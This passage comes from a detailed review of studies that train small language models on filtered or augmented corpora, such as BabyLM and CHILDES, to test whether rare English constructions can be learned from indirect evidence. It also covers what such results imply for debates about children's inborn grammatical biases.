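Misra and Mahowald also checked whether a model would learn any arrangement of these words about equally well, in which case the results would be weak evidence about English. They replaced the examples in the corpus with the same words in an order that English does not allow. One set of models trained on phrases like "a five beautiful days" and another on phrases like "five beautiful a days". The researchers then used the same method as before to test whether the models preferred the scrambled order to corrupted versions of it.

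| | Test for "a five beautiful days" | Test for "five beautiful a days" |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and numeral swapped | a beautiful five days | beautiful five a days |
| No article | five beautiful days | five beautiful days |
| No adjective | a five days | five a days |
| No numeral | a beautiful days | beautiful a days |

Models trained on either scrambled order learned it less well than the full-corpus models had learned the real one. Models trained on phrases like "five beautiful a days" passed only 37% of the tests for that order, but about 43% of the tests for the real construction, which they had never seen. Misra and Mahowald infer that other sentences in the corpus support the real order more than the scrambled ones.

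But the tests for the scrambled orders are harder. Without its article, each scrambled phrase becomes "five beautiful days", which is ordinary English. One of the tests also has the real construction as a competitor. A model could have learned the scrambled order quite well alongside the ordinary one and still fail because it assigns the ordinary phrase a higher probability. In the test for the real construction, none of the four competitors is ordinary English. The 37% therefore probably understates what the models had learned about the scrambled order, and the gap between it and 43% or 47% is not a fair measure of how much the rest of English helps.

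The result for the real construction does not depend on this comparison. Whether the researchers deleted the examples or replaced them with scrambled ones, the models passed more than twice as many items as they would have by guessing. The researchers also deliberately contaminated the corpus to check whether examples their search had missed could explain the result, and concluded that they could not.

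### Removing the related patterns

In the second experiment, Misra and Mahowald looked for the sentences that had helped. They picked four ordinary English patterns that share something with the construction.

| Pattern | Example | What it could teach a model |
|---|---|---|
| Another determiner before adjective, numeral and noun | "the beautiful five days" | "a" often replaces "the", so perhaps it can here |
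| "A" with "few", "couple" or "dozen" | "a few days" | "a" can go with a plural noun |
| A plural measure with a singular verb | "Five miles is a long way to go" | several units can count as one thing |
| Adjectives after "a" more often than numerals | "a beautiful day" | after "a", expect an adjective before a numeral |

For the first three patterns, the researchers removed the sentences that contained them. The fourth pattern is a difference in frequency. In the BabyLM corpus, "a" or "an" comes before an adjective 613,985 times and before a numeral 42,111 times, a ratio of 14.6 to 1. The researchers deleted 571,874 of the cases with adjectives to make the two equally common. This was by far their largest removal, so they also made a control corpus by deleting the same number of tokens at random and leaving all four patterns in place.

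They removed each pattern separately, once from a corpus without the construction and, where possible, once from one that still had it. They then measured the average SLOR of the grammatical test phrases.

In the corpora without the construction, every removal lowered the score. Balancing adjectives and numerals had the largest effect, followed by removing the two patterns that treat a plural measure as a unit ("a few days" and "five miles is"), then phrases like "the beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald report that removing patterns such as the singular use of measures made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Models trained on the control corpus, which had text deleted at random, scored higher than those that had lost any of the four patterns and almost as high as those that had lost only the construction, so the amount of text removed cannot explain the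 effects.

Most of the effects were smaller in the corpora that kept the construction, though removing measures with singular verbs still lowered the score significantly. One would expect this if the models rely on related patterns mainly when they have no examples of the construction to learn from.

This experiment comes closer than the fifteen filters to showing where the models' knowledge comes from, because the researchers named the likely sources in advance, removed them one by one, and found an effect each time.

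The meaning of the effects is less certain, because the researchers switched from accuracy to the score of the grammatical phrase alone. If "a beautiful five days" becomes less probable, the corrupted versions may too, and the model may still rank the grammatical phrase above them. This matters most for the largest effect, which came from balancing adjectives and numerals. That change deleted 93% of the places where an adjective follows "a" or "an", which would make "a beautiful" less expected in any phrase, including "a beautiful day". SLOR corrects for the frequency of single words but not of word pairs, so the drop may have little to do with the construction itself.

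The comparison with 4-gram models supports this reading. Misra and Mahowald trained such models on the same corpora and found that their scores changed only when adjectives and numerals were balanced. The effect of balancing therefore comes at least partly from which word tends to follow which, and the researchers describe this as a more surface-level explanation. The other three removals did not affect the 4-gram models in the same way, which suggests that the transformers had learned something more abstract from the removed sentences. However, this comparison is weaker evidence than the transformers' own scores, because the 2024 paper made it before the 4-gram results were corrected.

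The four patterns also differ in how indirect they are as evidence. "The beautiful five days" contains three of the construction's four words in the right order, so a model only has to accept "a" in place of "the". "Five miles is a long way to go" shares only the order of numeral and plural noun with the construction, so a model that learns from it has to connect a fact about verbs with a fact about articles. Yet removing this more distant pattern did more damage, which is perhaps the best sign in the study that the models had learned something about measures as units and were not just copying strings of words.

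### Variety among the examples

The third experiment returned to direct evidence and tested which examples are most useful. Misra and Mahowald divided 2,301 utterances with the construction into two halves. One half repeated a small range of words often, and the other had many different words that each occurred rarely. They divided the utterances in four ways, by the adjective, the numeral, the noun, or all three together. When they divided by all three, the repetitive half included "great many things" 42 times and "good many years" 21 times, while the varied half had phrases that occurred only once, such as "massive 108 years".

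Models trained on a varied half of the examples gave new examples scores about as high as models trained on all of them did, and sometimes higher. Models trained on a repetitive half saw more than a thousand examples but did no better than models that saw none, so they apparently learned nothing they could extend to new phrases.

Misra and Mahowald interpret this as sensitivity to variety. Seeing many different words in a position is a cue that other words can fill it too, whereas a model that repeatedly sees the same few words may treat them as fixed expressions. They point to similar findings about people, who extend a new pattern more readily after meeting it with a wider range of words. The result also counts against simple memorisation, because both halves have the same number of examples and exposure alone should have helped equally.

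The two halves differ in more than variety, though. In the division by adjective, "great" accounts for 355 examples, nearly a third of the repetitive half. Many of these may come from "a great many", which is almost a fixed expression and has little in common with "a beautiful five days". The varied half includes "staggering" and "measly", which also appear in Mahowald's test sentences, so models trained on it had already seen those adjectives in the right position. The overlap does not always favour the varied half, since "mere", "years" and "hours" occur in both the repetitive halves and the test material. Still, a stronger experiment would vary the number of different words while keeping the type of phrase the same.

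### Learning without strong inborn biases

Misra and Mahowald describe their results as an existence proof. In their view, the results show that a powerful all-purpose learner with only weak biases can pick up a rare and complex structure from the statistics of text, partly because it has learned related structures that are more common. They think this raises the possibility that people too could learn very rare structures without strong innate biases. The claim is modest in that it needs only one example of a learner that can do this with a realistic amount of text, and it leaves open whether children do the same.

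Misra and Mahowald consider their findings compatible with two theories of grammar. In construction grammar, which the linguist Adele Goldberg helped to develop, children learn pairings of form and meaning from what they hear, and the links between "a few days" and "a beautiful five days" would be links between such pairings. In the tradition that goes back to Chomsky's work of the 1960s, a speaker derives rare forms from the same underlying structures as common ones. In both theories, sentences that look different can share structure, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. The findings do count against the narrower assumption that a learner needs either examples of a rare structure or inborn knowledge of it.

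The study covers only one construction, and its authors acknowledge that the method is hard to extend. For every new structure, someone has to work out which other sentences might teach it, find them in the corpus, and train new models without them. Yang and colleagues describe their results on other structures as consistent with this study. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) found that models trained on similar amounts of text represent a diverse range of constructions, including some that look alike on the surface. The better the models represented constructions, the better they did on general BabyLM tests. But Rozner and colleagues used models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge and did not withhold anything, so their results support the claim that this much text can be enough but don't test whether related sentences can replace examples.

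Misra and Mahowald also tested only the form of the construction. A model can rank "a beautiful five days" above "a five beautiful days" without treating the five days as a single stretch of time, as a person would. *Unpacking Let Alone*, which builds directly on this study, found that its models learned the form of "let alone" but not its meaning.

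## The view that models miss the general rule

A person who knows the rule for "herself" can apply it to a name they first heard a minute ago. Some researchers doubt that language models have such general rules. They accept that models learn many individual patterns well, but argue that this knowledge stays tied to particular words, word orders or constructions. Their evidence comes from experiments that test whether models extend a rule to something new, such as an invented word, a more complex question or a related construction. Several infer that people bring biases to language learning that models lack.

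### Invented words

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Miyu Oba and colleagues added sentences to the training text instead of deleting them. The added sentences contained invented words, so the researchers knew exactly how often each word appeared in the training text and in which sentences. They borrowed the idea of using invented words from Jean Berko, who tested children with words like "wug" in a 1958 study.

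One item tests whether a model prefers "Wug has devoted herself" to "Wug has devoted himself", where "Wug" stands for an invented name. The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of evidence that Wug is female.

| Evidence | Added sentence | Compared with the test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Wug has devoted herself" | identical |
| Lexically indirect | "Wug is painting herself" | same structure, different words |
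| Syntactically indirect | "Wug judges her work" | different structure and words |

In the sense used so far, only "Wug judges her work" is indirect evidence.

The researchers did this for seven grammatical patterns, with 600 test pairs for each. They added each sentence up to 100 times to 16 million words of Wikipedia text, and trained a small transformer on the result to predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

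When the added sentences were identical to the test sentences, accuracy generally rose with the number of repetitions. When they shared only the structure, accuracy rose more slowly but steadily for four of the seven patterns, including the agreement of "this" and "these" with a noun. To the researchers' surprise, the models did not learn the other three patterns, which included the choice between "herself" and "himself". Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

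One of these sentences, "Every lion hunts what no prey can wug", shows that "wug" takes an object, because "what" is its object. A model that had learned this should prefer "Some trees wugged the car" to "Some trees wugged", but the more often the models trained on such sentences, the less accurate they became. The researchers suspect that the models had learned only that nothing comes after "wug", which is the last word in the added sentences. If so, the models relied on word order where a person would use the structure of the sentence.

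The scores are hard to interpret, though. Models that had never seen the invented verb passed 90% of the pairs like "Some trees wugged the car", so something other than exposure to the verb must explain those results, perhaps a general preference for sentences with an object, or the researchers' correction for sentence length. Some of the indirect evidence is also weaker than it looks. "Wug judges her work" doesn't establish that Wug is a woman, even when repeated a hundred times, because a man can judge a woman's work too.

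The best evidence against this view comes from a follow-up experiment in the same study. In the main experiment, each invented word was an arbitrary symbol without a plural ending, so its form did not show whether it was singular or plural. The researchers then replaced the symbols with word-like inventions that took the usual plural "-s". With no added sentences, the models passed 81% to 91% of the pairs in three tests of number agreement, compared with 47% to 62% for the symbols. The models could therefore extend number agreement to new words, as long as the words had normal English endings.

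The models often failed to learn a hidden property of one new word from a few sentences and then use it in a different sentence. If people can do this easily, as the researchers assume without testing people on the same items, the failure is a weakness. But it is a weakness in learning words, and a model could have it and still know the general rule for agreement. Oba and colleagues also caution that larger models might behave differently.

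### Questions with two auxiliary verbs

Yes/no questions offer a more direct test, because researchers can withhold the sentences that show which rule is correct. The two candidate rules described earlier are to move the main clause's auxiliary to the front, or to move the first auxiliary. They give the same result when a sentence has only one auxiliary, and also when the main clause's auxiliary comes first, as in "The newts do see my yak who does fly", where "do" moves under either rule.

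Moving the main auxiliary and moving the first auxiliary produce different questions only when a clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject noun and the main auxiliary, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". The correct question begins with "Do", but moving the first auxiliary would put "Don't" at the front.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, withheld this kind of question from training. They trained networks to read a sentence in an artificial version of English with a 75-word vocabulary and either copy it or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. The networks learned to copy statements like the one about newts who don't fly, but never saw a question formed from one. The researchers then asked for such questions and checked which auxiliary the networks put first.

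The researchers trained nine combinations of network type and attention, each from 100 starting points. Eight of the nine learned the training task, and six of those usually moved the first auxiliary. LSTMs moved the main auxiliary in only 1% to 5% of cases, depending on the kind of attention.

Details with no obvious connection to grammar made a large difference. A related network called a GRU moved the main auxiliary 78% of the time with one kind of attention and 17% with another. Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs came from a function that keeps a GRU's internal values between −1 and 1. Adding such a limit to the LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%. Even networks of one design ranged from 17% to 90%, depending only on their random starting values and the order of the training examples.

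Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree for each sentence consistently followed the structural rule, both on this task and on a second task, which was to change the tense of verbs. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may need syntactic structure in the learner's architecture, at least when it learns from text alone.

However, these networks were trained on a much narrower task than a language model's, in an artificial language with few sentence types. Warstadt's best billion-word models, which learned to predict words in ordinary text, did about as well without the deciding questions as with them, so the earlier failures do not extend to neural networks in general. But children use the structural rule after hearing far fewer than a billion words, and most of what they hear is simpler than written text.

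Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, therefore trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words of speech addressed to children, taken from CHILDES, a database of recorded conversations. They did not filter the text, because deciding questions are already very rare in it. The models predicted this kind of speech better than a 5-gram model did, and most scored above 90% on most of 24 simpler grammar tests.

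For each test item, the researchers started from a statement such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six candidate questions by moving, copying or deleting auxiliaries. They recorded which candidate each model found most probable. Three of the six show what was at stake:

- "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" is the correct question.
- "Has the dog who seen a boy did try?" follows the first-auxiliary rule.
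- "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" mixes the two rules, by putting the first auxiliary at the front but deleting the main one.

The models chose the mixed type most often and the correct type second least often. Yedetore and colleagues report that over 70% of the questions the models preferred depended at least partly on word order.

Four of the six candidates depend at least partly on word order, so a model choosing at random would pick one of them 67% of the time. The models did so only slightly more often, 73% to 74% of the time. The question they chose most often was also not the one that the first-auxiliary rule produces. The experiment clearly shows that the models had not learned the correct rule, but it is weaker evidence that they had learned the wrong one.

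In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the same kind of speech. Some of the networks had first learned to predict words in the larger body of speech. Even so, the networks generalised more in line with the first-auxiliary rule than with the correct one, and their choices also depended on the particular words in a sentence.

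Yedetore and colleagues concluded that children either have stronger biases than these networks or rely on information that a sequence of words does not contain. They also suggested that choosing among six candidates may be harder than choosing between two, which would explain why the same models did well on the simpler grammar tests.

Yang and colleagues list several changes that improved results in later work, including training models to predict words, training for much longer, using text with richer syntax, and supplying information about meaning. Supplying meaning fits the idea that children learn from more than word sequences. On richer syntax, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that models adopt the structural rule when enough of their training sentences have one clause embedded in the middle of another, even though every question they train on fits both rules. Statements with a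 clause embedded this way, such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", can apparently serve as indirect evidence for the question rule.

Yang and colleagues point out that most of these successes come from artificial languages, although their own models scored above chance on child-scale English text. The early failures therefore show that a general-purpose network doesn't reliably find the structural rule, but they no longer support the claim that it needs built-in grammatical trees to do so.

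### Sentences with two gaps

In questions like "What did you see?", the word "what" is the object of "see", but it comes at the front of the sentence and leaves the usual object position empty. Linguists call the displaced word or phrase a filler, the empty position a gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. In "I know who you talked with ___ yesterday", the filler is "who" and the line marks the gap. Normally neither can occur without the other, so "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" and "I know that you talked with yesterday" are both ungrammatical.

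Gaps are also impossible in certain parts of a sentence, which linguists call islands. Subjects are often islands, so "I know who John's talking to ___ is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested several language models on filler-gap dependencies and islands. They concluded that the models had learned both from text, and that no inborn bias is therefore needed to explain how people learn them.

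*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, published online in *Linguistic Inquiry* in 2024) challenged this conclusion with two exceptions to the island rules. In both, a second gap allows a gap that would otherwise be impossible.

- A parasitic gap: "I know who John's talking to ___ is going to annoy ___ soon."
- Across-the-board movement: "I know who John met ___ recently and is going to annoy ___ soon."

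Either sentence becomes ungrammatical if "you" fills its second gap. A learner who knows only that fillers need gaps and that gaps cannot occur inside islands would not predict this.

The researchers tested seven models on 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement. Yedetore and colleagues had trained the smallest models on speech to children, equivalent to about ten months of a child's language input. Two other models had trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, or about eight years' worth. The largest, including OpenAI's GPT-3, had trained on thousands of years' worth.

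For each sentence, they compared the probability of "soon", which leaves the second gap open, with that of "you", which fills it. The difference in log-probability is

Δ = log P(soon | preceding words) − log P(you | preceding words)

On the direct measure, a model succeeds if Δ is above zero when the beginning of the sentence contains "who". GPT-3 succeeded on 41% of the parasitic gaps and 72% of the across-the-board sentences. The other models succeeded on at most 18% and 30%, respectively, so they usually preferred the ungrammatical sentence.

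This measure may be unfair, because "annoy you" is a common phrase and "annoy soon" is not. The researchers therefore added a relative measure, which compares Δ after "who" with Δ after a beginning with no filler, "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy". The model succeeds if "who" makes "soon" more probable relative to "you", even if "you" is still the more probable word.

Suppose a model gives "soon" a probability of 0.01 and "you" 0.04 after "who", and 0.001 and 0.05 after "that". Then Δ is about −1.4 after "who" and −3.9 after "that". The model fails on the direct measure because it still prefers "you" to "soon" after "who", but it succeeds on the relative measure because Δ is higher after "who" than after "that".

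All but one model scored higher on the relative measure, though only the two trained on the most text did convincingly well. The Wikipedia transformer succeeded on only 14% of the parasitic gaps. A model unaffected by "who" would score about 50%, so "who" usually shifted this model's predictions in the wrong direction.

#### Adding examples

A failure like this could mean that the training text contains too little evidence or that the model is a poor learner. To separate the two, Lan and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia transformer with 200 extra sentences for each construction, half with a filler and two gaps and half with no filler or gaps. The added sentences, such as "I know who John's attitude towards ___ upset ___ yesterday", were simpler than the test sentences.

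| Success rate, before → after | Parasitic gaps | Across-the-board movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measure | 1.3% → 5.3% | 13.7% → 35.8% |
| Relative measure | 14.4% → 65.5% | 56.7% → 97.2% |

The researchers infer that the transformer could learn more about both constructions, but that its Wikipedia training data contained too little evidence. Since 90 million tokens is a realistic amount of language for a child, a child without special biases would probably face the same shortage. Yet English speakers know which of these sentences are grammatical. The researchers therefore think it more likely that people are born with a bias that favours this knowledge. They call this conclusion tentative, partly because researchers still understand little about how such networks work and what biases they have.

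The retraining experiment shows that this transformer can use direct evidence. It doesn't show that the text is too poor to learn the rule from, because Wikipedia may contain indirect evidence that a better general-purpose learner could use, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Their added sentences also begin with the same words as the test sentences, "I know who John", and sometimes share their endings, such as "annoy soon". They note that a model could do well on the relative measure by associating "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you". Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the template.

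*Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a post on a reading group's blog, questions a more basic assumption in how the article interprets its results, that language models can represent good general-purpose learners whether or not they resemble people. If a model is a poor stand-in for such learners, its failure reveals little about the training text. Lan and colleagues answer that engineers have designed these networks over decades to capture patterns in language, so any hidden biases are more likely to help than to hurt. This is plausible for common patterns but less so for rare ones, which hardly affect the average prediction error that engineers try to reduce.

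Larger models do much better. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4's judgments of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English and largely as expected in Norwegian. This study scored the models' judgments of sentences instead of comparing the probabilities of two words, so both the measure and the size of the models may have contributed to the improvement. The result shows that at least some language models can handle parasitic gaps. It does not refute the argument about children, because GPT-4 trained on vastly more words than any child hears.

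The article's two conclusions therefore differ in strength. The models trained on a realistic amount of text had not learned the exceptions, so their success on simpler islands doesn't show that a child could learn the whole system without inborn biases. The further claim that people have such biases depends on how well one transformer can represent every unbiased learner.

### From one construction to another

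Many linguists believe that filler-gap dependencies share a single underlying structure, even though the sentences containing them look very different. A learner with access to this structure could use a common construction to learn about a rare one. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LSTM does this.

They took an LSTM trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and trained it again with 864 added sentences of a single type. In one version, these were clefts like "It is these snacks that Mary bought ___ today", together with similar sentences without a gap, like "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". The researchers then tested whether it had improved on other constructions.

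The study measured how surprising the words after the verb were with and without a filler. A filler should make a gap less surprising and an ordinary object more surprising. The table combines both effects in one number, which should be well below zero if the model links fillers with gaps.

| Construction | Original LSTM | Clefts added | Topicalised sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft: "It is these snacks that Mary bought ___ today" | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
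| Embedded question: "I know what Mary bought ___ today" | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| "Tough" sentence: "These snacks are tough to buy ___ here" | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalisation: "These snacks, Mary bought ___ today" | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

The original LSTM had already linked fillers with gaps in every construction except topicalisation, in which a phrase moves to the front for emphasis. Training on clefts did not help with topicalisation. It improved the LSTM's performance on islands in clefts and embedded questions but made it less sensitive to islands in "tough" sentences. Howitt and colleagues concluded that the model learns each construction separately, from its surface features, and that models of language acquisition need specifically linguistic biases.

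But the LSTM didn't properly learn topicalisation even from topicalised examples. The figure of −0.12 is not significantly different from zero. The LSTM learned that a gap is more likely after a fronted phrase, but not that an ordinary object is less likely. Howitt and colleagues see this as a further sign that the model lacks the right biases.

It also weakens the test of transfer. The LSTM had already learned the basic dependency in the other three constructions, so topicalisation was the only one where training on clefts could have added it. If direct examples were not enough for this LSTM to learn topicalisation, its failure to do so from clefts is little evidence about whether it applies what it learns from one construction to another. A better test would use a construction that the model has not yet learned but can learn from direct examples.

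Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, removed constructions instead of adding them. They first built a program to find three constructions in transcribed speech: main-clause questions ("Who did the professor praise?"), embedded questions ("I wonder who the professor praised") and relative clauses ("the professor who the student praised"). They ran it on 2.8 million utterances from 57 collections of conversations with English-speaking children.

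Main-clause questions were roughly ten times as common as either embedded questions or relative clauses. Recordings of one child, Laura, between 15 and 42 months show a similar imbalance. The adults around her produced 1,383 main-clause questions with an object gap, but only 212 embedded questions and 137 relative clauses with one. A child who could transfer knowledge from main-clause questions would therefore have much more evidence for the rarer constructions.

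To test whether models do this, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on about two million tokens of speech to children with one of the three constructions removed. They trained control models on text with the same number of sentences, of the same lengths, removed at random. They trained 15 Llama models and 15 GPT-2 models, and tested them on minimal pairs for all three constructions.

Removing a construction from the Llama models' training data significantly lowered their accuracy on it. The researchers interpret this as a sign of piecemeal learning, in which models learn each construction largely from its own examples. But some transfer can remain even when accuracy falls. The fifteen-filter study also found losses for most structures, yet its models usually kept most of their advantage over chance. Measuring transfer therefore requires comparing the filtered models' accuracy with chance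 as well as with the control models' accuracy.

The pattern across constructions also suggests some transfer. Removing main-clause questions significantly affected the Llama models' results on embedded questions and relative clauses. Removing either of those had no significant effect on the other constructions. In the GPT-2 models, removing embedded questions had no significant effect even on the test of embedded questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, because main-clause questions are so frequent, models may generalise from them to the rarer constructions but not in the other direction. This would be a limited form of the learning from related sentences that Misra and Mahowald found.

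The GPT-2 models had 705 million parameters, more than 300 for every token of training text, and were trained on that text for ten epochs. Such models can easily memorise their training sentences, so they may generalise less than models trained on more text. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary.

All these experiments infer what a model has learned from its predictions. But a model could have a partly shared representation of fillers and gaps and still make poor predictions for a rare construction. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) instead altered models' internal states and observed how their predictions changed. If an alteration identified using one construction has the matching effect in another, the model is using some of the same mechanisms for both. They found such shared structure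 across English filler-gap constructions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn each construction entirely separately.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) applied a similar method to a model trained on the BabyLM corpus, using wh-questions and topicalisation, which differ greatly in frequency. The results suggest that even this amount of text can produce shared mechanisms, but that they remain sensitive to particular items. The study found that models need far more data than people to reach comparable generalisations, and it too argues for language-specific biases in models of acquisition. The models do seem able to form at least a partly shared representation, so on this evidence the argument for inborn biases rests on how much text they need.

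## The view that these tests cannot yet be compared with human learning

If a model needs more text than a child, it may lack an inborn bias that children have, or the difference could come from its lack of sight, hearing or anyone to talk to. Some researchers therefore hold that we cannot yet learn much about children from either the successes or the failures of language models. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman set out the conditions under which a result would apply to people. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed later work and concluded that it still rests on too many untested assumptions.

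### What success and failure can show

Warstadt and Bowman use "advantage" to mean anything that helps a learner acquire a piece of grammar. An advantage can be inborn, such as a bias towards rules based on phrases, or come from the environment, such as hearing examples of the structure. Researchers can take one advantage away and test whether the learner still succeeds, as they do when they withhold a structure from the training data.

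Their example is "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which has clauses embedded three deep. A researcher deletes every sentence with this much embedding from the training data and tests whether a model still prefers "lives" to "live". Suppose children have no inborn bias towards phrase structure, but can connect words with what they see. If a text-only model without such a bias passes, a child should manage too, because seeing what people are talking about can only help. If the model fails, it may have needed the deleted sentences, or it may have been slow to learn what singular and plural forms are for because it has never seen one girl or several girls.

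A model's success applies to children if the model has no advantage that they lack, and its failure applies to them if it has every advantage that they have. The first condition is much easier to come close to meeting, because researchers can reduce a model's training text but cannot give it everything a child experiences. So the method is better at showing that an inborn bias is unnecessary than that it is necessary. By this standard, the models' failures on yes/no questions and parasitic gaps are weak evidence for inborn grammar.

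Even if a model clearly succeeded on these tests, people might still have an inborn grammatical bias that they could manage without, because a child born with some grammatical knowledge would have a head start over one who had to learn it.

### What counts as an unfair advantage

The table gives Warstadt and Bowman's rough list of what each side has and the other lacks.

| | Children's advantages | Models' advantages |
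|---|---|---|
| Environment | sight, touch and movement; conversation; acting on their surroundings; the melody and rhythm of speech | more text; edited writing; punctuation |
| Built in | more adjustable connections; general learning biases; perhaps biases specific to language | exact arithmetic; larger working memory |

Children and models each have advantages the other lacks, which can make both a model's failures and its successes hard to compare with human learning. The fifteen-filter study, for instance, used 83 million tokens, within the range a child might hear by puberty. But the text was Wikipedia, where punctuation marks the boundaries of phrases and editors have removed most errors.

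One of Warstadt and Bowman's own figures suggests that text has a greater benefit over speech than the fairly limited one they describe. At the time, the best model trained on audio passed only 58% of the pairs in a spoken version of BLiMP, while text models trained on 100 million words passed over 79%. Like infants, models trained on audio first have to find the words in a stream of sound.

Attempts to give models some of the advantages children have, such as images and interaction, have not helped much so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition to train models on at most 100 million words. In earlier rounds, no model trained with images beat the organisers' baseline models, and no model that learned by interacting with another model beat the text-only entries. This may mean that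 images and interaction matter little for grammar, or that engineers have not yet found a good way to use them.

Inborn advantages are harder to compare. Warstadt and Bowman define a learner's innate advantage as the probability that it would arrive at an acceptable grammar in a typical environment:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e for which L(e) is in H\*

Here e is an environment, meaning one body of language that a learner might encounter. P(e) is the probability of that environment, L(e) is the grammar that learner L would acquire from it, and H\* is the set of grammars that would pass as a native speaker's. Suppose three possible environments have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A learner who acquires an acceptable grammar in the first and third has an advantage of 0.7, and one who does so only in the first has an advantage of 0.5.

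Nobody can calculate this for a child, because it would require knowing what children would learn from language they never hear. But under this definition, a less flexible learner can have the greater advantage, contrary to a common assumption. A learner that can consider only a few grammars will do very well if most of them resemble English. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier argued that children could infer the question rule from indirect evidence, using a learner that chose among a few types of formal grammar. Warstadt and Bowman point out that this restriction gave it a considerable initial advantage over an LSTM or transformer.

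Neural networks also have biases. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2021) collects statements by researchers who use networks to study what a learner without prior grammatical knowledge could acquire. Warstadt and Bowman cite Baroni as a sceptic who thinks the networks' biases are too strong for this purpose. They reply that a newly initialised network is probably less biased towards the right rules than a newborn is. Most of the networks that McCoy and colleagues trained on artificial questions favoured the wrong rule, which supports this reply.

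Networks also seem to favour natural languages to some extent. Millière describes experiments by Julie Kallini and colleagues in which GPT-2 models learned ordinary English more efficiently than versions of it with scrambled word order. Millière uses these results to answer critics who say that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. But the results also mean that a model's success may depend partly on a bias that happens to suit human language, as we would expect if Baroni's objection is right.

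### Ten passes over the same text

Researchers usually train a small model on its corpus several times, whereas a child hears each utterance once. Bazin and colleagues report that the studies they reviewed trained most models for three to ten passes, and argue that a limit of 100 million words therefore understates how much input a model receives.

Ten passes over 100 million words come to a billion words of exposure. Recordings of American families suggest that a child hears roughly two to seven million words a year. At that rate, a child would take about 14 to 50 years to hear 100 million words, and about 143 to 500 years to hear a billion.

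The larger figures exaggerate the difference, because the training data still contains only 100 million words of distinct text. If a structure occurs in 500 sentences, ten passes repeat those sentences for a total of 5,000 exposures, while a billion words of new text would contain about 5,000 different examples. Misra and Mahowald's models gained nothing from repetitive examples of "a beautiful five days", so extra copies probably help less than new examples. The advantage of ten passes is somewhere between none and tenfold, and Bazin and colleagues do not estimate it.

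The organisers of the BabyLM challenge originally set no limit on passes through the training data. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers – The BabyLM Challenge*, gave two reasons, that models of this size tend to need several passes to perform at their best, and that people remember language and can go on learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for the second reason. To work like another pass, a memory would have to preserve the wording of a sentence, and a child would need such memories of nearly everything they had heard.

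The organisers have since moved towards the critics' position. In 2025 they introduced a limit on how much text a model could see during training, and Choshen and colleagues now set it at a billion words, usually ten passes through the corpus. They accept that children do not hear the same input repeatedly and consider hundreds of repetitions implausible, though they still say that children's memories of what they hear may matter. Entrants must also submit copies of their model saved during training, including one after 100 million words. If the corpus is that size, this copy shows roughly what a model learns from a single pass.

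In a filtering experiment, the full-corpus model and the filtered model make the same number of passes over their training data, so repetition does not bias the comparison between them. But repetition matters when researchers apply the result to children, because the filtered model has had several chances to learn from each piece of indirect evidence.

### Speech, writing and the choice of model

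Children who cannot yet read learn from speech, including the books that adults read to them. Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on how much of a model's training text should be transcribed speech. The share ranged from 0% to 100%. Even for a single corpus, the share depends on what counts as speech. The 2026 BabyLM corpus contains about 99 million words, of which 28.4 million come from conversations with children, 7.8 million from other conversations and 21.8 million from film subtitles. Together these make up 59% of the corpus, but the share falls to 37% if subtitles, which are often translations of written scripts, are not counted as speech.

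Entrants may also use other text. The 2024 winning model took two thirds of its training text from other sources, which reduced the share of transcribed speech to about 19%.

Bazin and colleagues infer more broadly from these differences that language models and children learn differently. They argue that if models learned as children do, more childlike input should make a difference. Across the studies they compared, however, more speech did not consistently improve grammar scores. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words, for example, passed 61% of BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia.

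This inference depends on children learning grammar less well from the language of an encyclopaedia, which nobody has established. Bazin and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that speech addressed to children helps them learn English, but at least two of them concern vocabulary. They also mention the Tsimane, a people of Bolivia whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. Models do not all show the same pattern either, since Yang and colleagues' models did better on grammar tests after training on speech-heavy text than after training on Wikipedia.

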